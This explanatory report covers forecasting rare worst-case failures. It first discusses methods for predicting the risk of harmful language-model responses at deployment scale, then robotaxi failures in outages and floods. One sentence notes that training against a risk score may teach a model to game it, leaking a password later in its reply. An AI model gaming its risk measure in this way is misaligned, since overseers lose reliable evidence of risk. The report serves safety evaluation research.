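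In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, with 96 layouts in the test and 1,920 in deployment. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for higher reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. The method did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, reducing the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

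How much the method changes the model's ordinary behaviour depends on where one measures it. At the first token the model generates, which almost always just opens its reasoning, the method changed the password model over a hundred times less than training against leaks did. At the first token of the reply, it changed the model about half as much as training against leaks did. On 16 ordinary prompts, the models trained for forecasting answered 14 to 16 normally, whereas those trained against leaks answered at most nine normally. In the first attempts on the WildChat prompts, however, both kinds of training ruined the models' replies.

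A gentler version is designed to straighten the tail while keeping the scores near their original values. On WildChat, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, which reduced a typical error to a little over half its former size. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The model's replies stayed normal and its highest risks generally fell, but each of the 40 sets contained at least one prompt that became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of ten.

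These tests are small, and the largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. Their method also needs deployment-sized sets of inputs for training, so they expect it to be most useful to developers who must make many later forecasts from small tests. Training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, for example if a model learns to leak the password later in its reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

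### Predicting risk on unseen queries without a fitted tail

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because estimating the probability of any harmful response takes many samples. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to avoid this shortcut. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose probability of a harmful response is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed τ is

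1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of test queries have a probability above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries will include one.

The researchers took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, used a random 30% as the test and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions matched the results closely at different values of τ. But the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test, and nearly every request in it had other paraphrases in the test. The formula also gives zero probability to anything worse than the worst test query, because F(τ) is 1 from that point on. The result supports using estimated probabilities of harm in place of fixed sentences, but it doesn't test extrapolation into an unseen tail.

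### When an unseen tail can be forecast

This forecast needs a score that measures how close each query came to a failure, a test that includes the kinds of query that cause the worst cases, and a tail that keeps its shape beyond the test. The last requirement is harder to meet the further the forecast extends beyond the test. The table shows how the earlier example changes if the tail has the same level and slope at the one-in-1,000 query but a different shape parameter beyond it.

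| Shape parameter ξ | One-in-100,000 query | One-in-a-billion query |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 11% | 17% |
| 0 (straight line) | 16% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 29% | over 99.9% |

Assuming the wrong shape changes the forecast by less than a factor of two when extrapolating over two orders of magnitude. Over six orders, the forecast could range from a query that usually fails to cause harm to one that almost always causes it. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest that reaching billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but this underestimates how much the forecast would then depend on an untested assumption about the shape.

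Developers with 10,000 test queries can partly check the forecast themselves by fitting the line to a random 1,000 and seeing whether it predicts the worst of the other 9,000. If it doesn't, the method doesn't suit the model or the queries. Even if it does, they have shown only that the line holds for about one order of magnitude, and they would still miss a dangerous kind of query that is absent from all 10,000.

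Changes in what users ask are harder to check for. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that test and deployment inputs can be almost identical by two standard measures of overall difference, yet have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough. A beta test with typical users therefore can't guarantee a good forecast, even if its queries closely resemble later ones on average.

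A developer can correct the forecast if it knows a limit on how much more common high-risk queries will be in deployment than in the test. If they are at most ten times as common, the developer can forecast for ten times as many queries, which raises the figure in the example from 16% to 26%. But people trying to misuse a model adapt their queries to it and share the ones that work, so a query that was one in a billion during testing can quickly become common.

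Jones and colleagues intend their forecasts to inform release decisions. They also suggest using them after release, by tracking the highest probability seen so far and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Their experiments simulate deployments but don't include an actual release decision. Such decisions would also need estimates of the forecasts' uncertainty, which they leave to future work. For example, a developer might release a model only if no query had more than a 20% chance of producing a harmful response. The forecast of 16% would meet that limit, but even if the fitted line were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 queries would have about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 20%.

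## What deployed systems have shown under rare conditions

Developers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can forecast the worst one in deployment. A system in public use can also fail in ways that nobody thought to define or test. Deployment records can reveal such failures, but they seldom show how often to expect them. The conditions may have occurred only once, and there is usually no control group to show what would have happened without the system.

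Robotaxis have an unusually detailed public record. US companies must report robotaxi crashes, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led regulators and city officials to demand an explanation from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

### Crash rates over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes crash rates for its cars driving without a human at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles this way in five US metropolitan areas. That is close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers would require. Waymo reports on outcomes more common than deaths, for which the same mileage supports firmer conclusions. The table gives crashes per million miles.

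| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, just under nine crashes, is about 85% below the human benchmark.

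The benchmark comes from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. It includes impaired and distracted drivers, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, provides a partial check. The institute's researchers judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough to report to the police, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

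The average advantage over human drivers is therefore large and fairly well supported in the places studied, but it may not carry over to new conditions. For example, none of the five areas gets much snow, and in July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless operations in Denver, which does.

The crash rates also exclude failures that don't involve a collision, such as a car stopping at a junction and blocking an ambulance, even if the patient dies.

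### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers came more slowly, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

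The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. A San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a later city hearing reports at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate vehicle, although one car could stop several times.

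These figures don't give a failure rate for dark signals. Waymo said in a blog post after the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo didn't report how many happened at dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. City agencies identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service but before it cleared its cars from the streets. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Emergency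 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

The agencies believe that some incidents went unrecorded because their staff had more urgent work. They also acknowledge that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the outage itself. Nobody counted how often human drivers blocked emergency vehicles that evening, so the record can't show how much worse the robotaxis made things overall.

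### Why tests of single cars would miss the problem

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it said they had worked well in smaller outages. Neither its blog post nor its filing mentions a test in which a large fleet needed help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and he called the incident an "operational management failure".

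An invented example shows how a rise in requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten remote workers each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 16 requests arrive each minute, cars seldom wait long. If 24 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 12 minutes. The service would break down even if every car handled a dark signal correctly when tested alone.

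An average failure rate per car can also hide the problem. Suppose each of 829 cars is stuck for one hour in every 1,000. If the cars get stuck independently, ten or more will be stuck together in only about one hour in 50 million. If one shared cause stops them all, the average rate per car is the same, but all 829 are stuck at once for one hour in every 1,000. Like Waymo's cars, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu have stopped together. At least 100 stopped abruptly in traffic in one city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

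An existing kind of stress test could probably have caught the weakness before December. A tester could have raised the share of dark signals in steps and calculated how long cars in a fleet of the size then in use would wait for an answer at each step. The calculation doesn't require a driving simulator, but it does require an estimate of how often a car requests help at a dark signal, which the smaller outages could have provided. The hard part was choosing the scenario, because the tester had to think of testing the remote workers as well as the cars.

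An earlier emergency had also shown that the hotline could fail. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

After the December outage, Waymo set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and ask for help less often. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and begun to prioritise urgent problems. It declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large an outage the new arrangements could handle.

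Asking for help less often may lead to more mistakes at junctions, because the checks may have prevented some. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the share of requests in which a remote worker told a car not to proceed. Dropping most of the checks adds little risk if that share is tiny, but otherwise the change may have caused some collisions while preventing some blocked junctions.

The next emergency may also differ from the last. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. An earthquake could bring down mobile networks as well as power lines and cut cars off from remote help, and replaying the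 December outage would not test for that.

San Francisco's agencies want companies to write emergency plans, test them in tabletop and on-road exercises, and update them as their fleets grow. Fleet size matters because passing a test with 80 cars is weak evidence that 800 cars sharing the same remote workers would pass.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with the affected driving system.

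In this case the car detected the danger but responded badly. Waymo describes the fault as specific to higher-speed roads, so a test that used only slow streets could have missed it. A stress test that varied water depth and road type together would have had a good chance of finding it.

Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. In the meantime, it kept cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This protects a car only if Waymo knows about the risk before the road floods.

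On 20 May, a month after the April incident, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta. An empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

A journalist riding in another car got stuck three times in one journey. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), she describes the car driving into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is right, this was a different fault from the one in April, when the car had slowed down. Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that a handful of others were delayed. The company suspended service in six cities after that week's storms.

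Testers could have examined the interim remedy without putting a car near water. For past flash floods, they could compare when streets flooded with when the first official alert went out, to estimate how often alerts come too late, as in Atlanta. The comparison wouldn't help with floods unrelated to weather. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to a burst water main.

The next reported case was in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, and this time Waymo had warning. It tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused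 traffic jams. Five days later, Waymo stopped Bay Area rides before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving week had arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

These incidents don't show whether robotaxis handle floods better or worse than people do. The Atlanta storm submerged several ordinary cars, and nobody knows how many human drivers reached the same water and turned back. A fair comparison would require knowing how often robotaxis and people each came to a flooded road and how often each drove in.

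Suspending service in storms also affects the published crash rates. The human benchmark covers driving throughout the year, including hours when Waymo had parked its cars because of the weather. This probably has little effect on the average. If 5% of human injury crashes happened during those hours, excluding those crashes would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 3.58 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 81%. But Waymo's mileage provides less evidence of how its cars would drive in a storm as the company gets more reliable at parking them beforehand.
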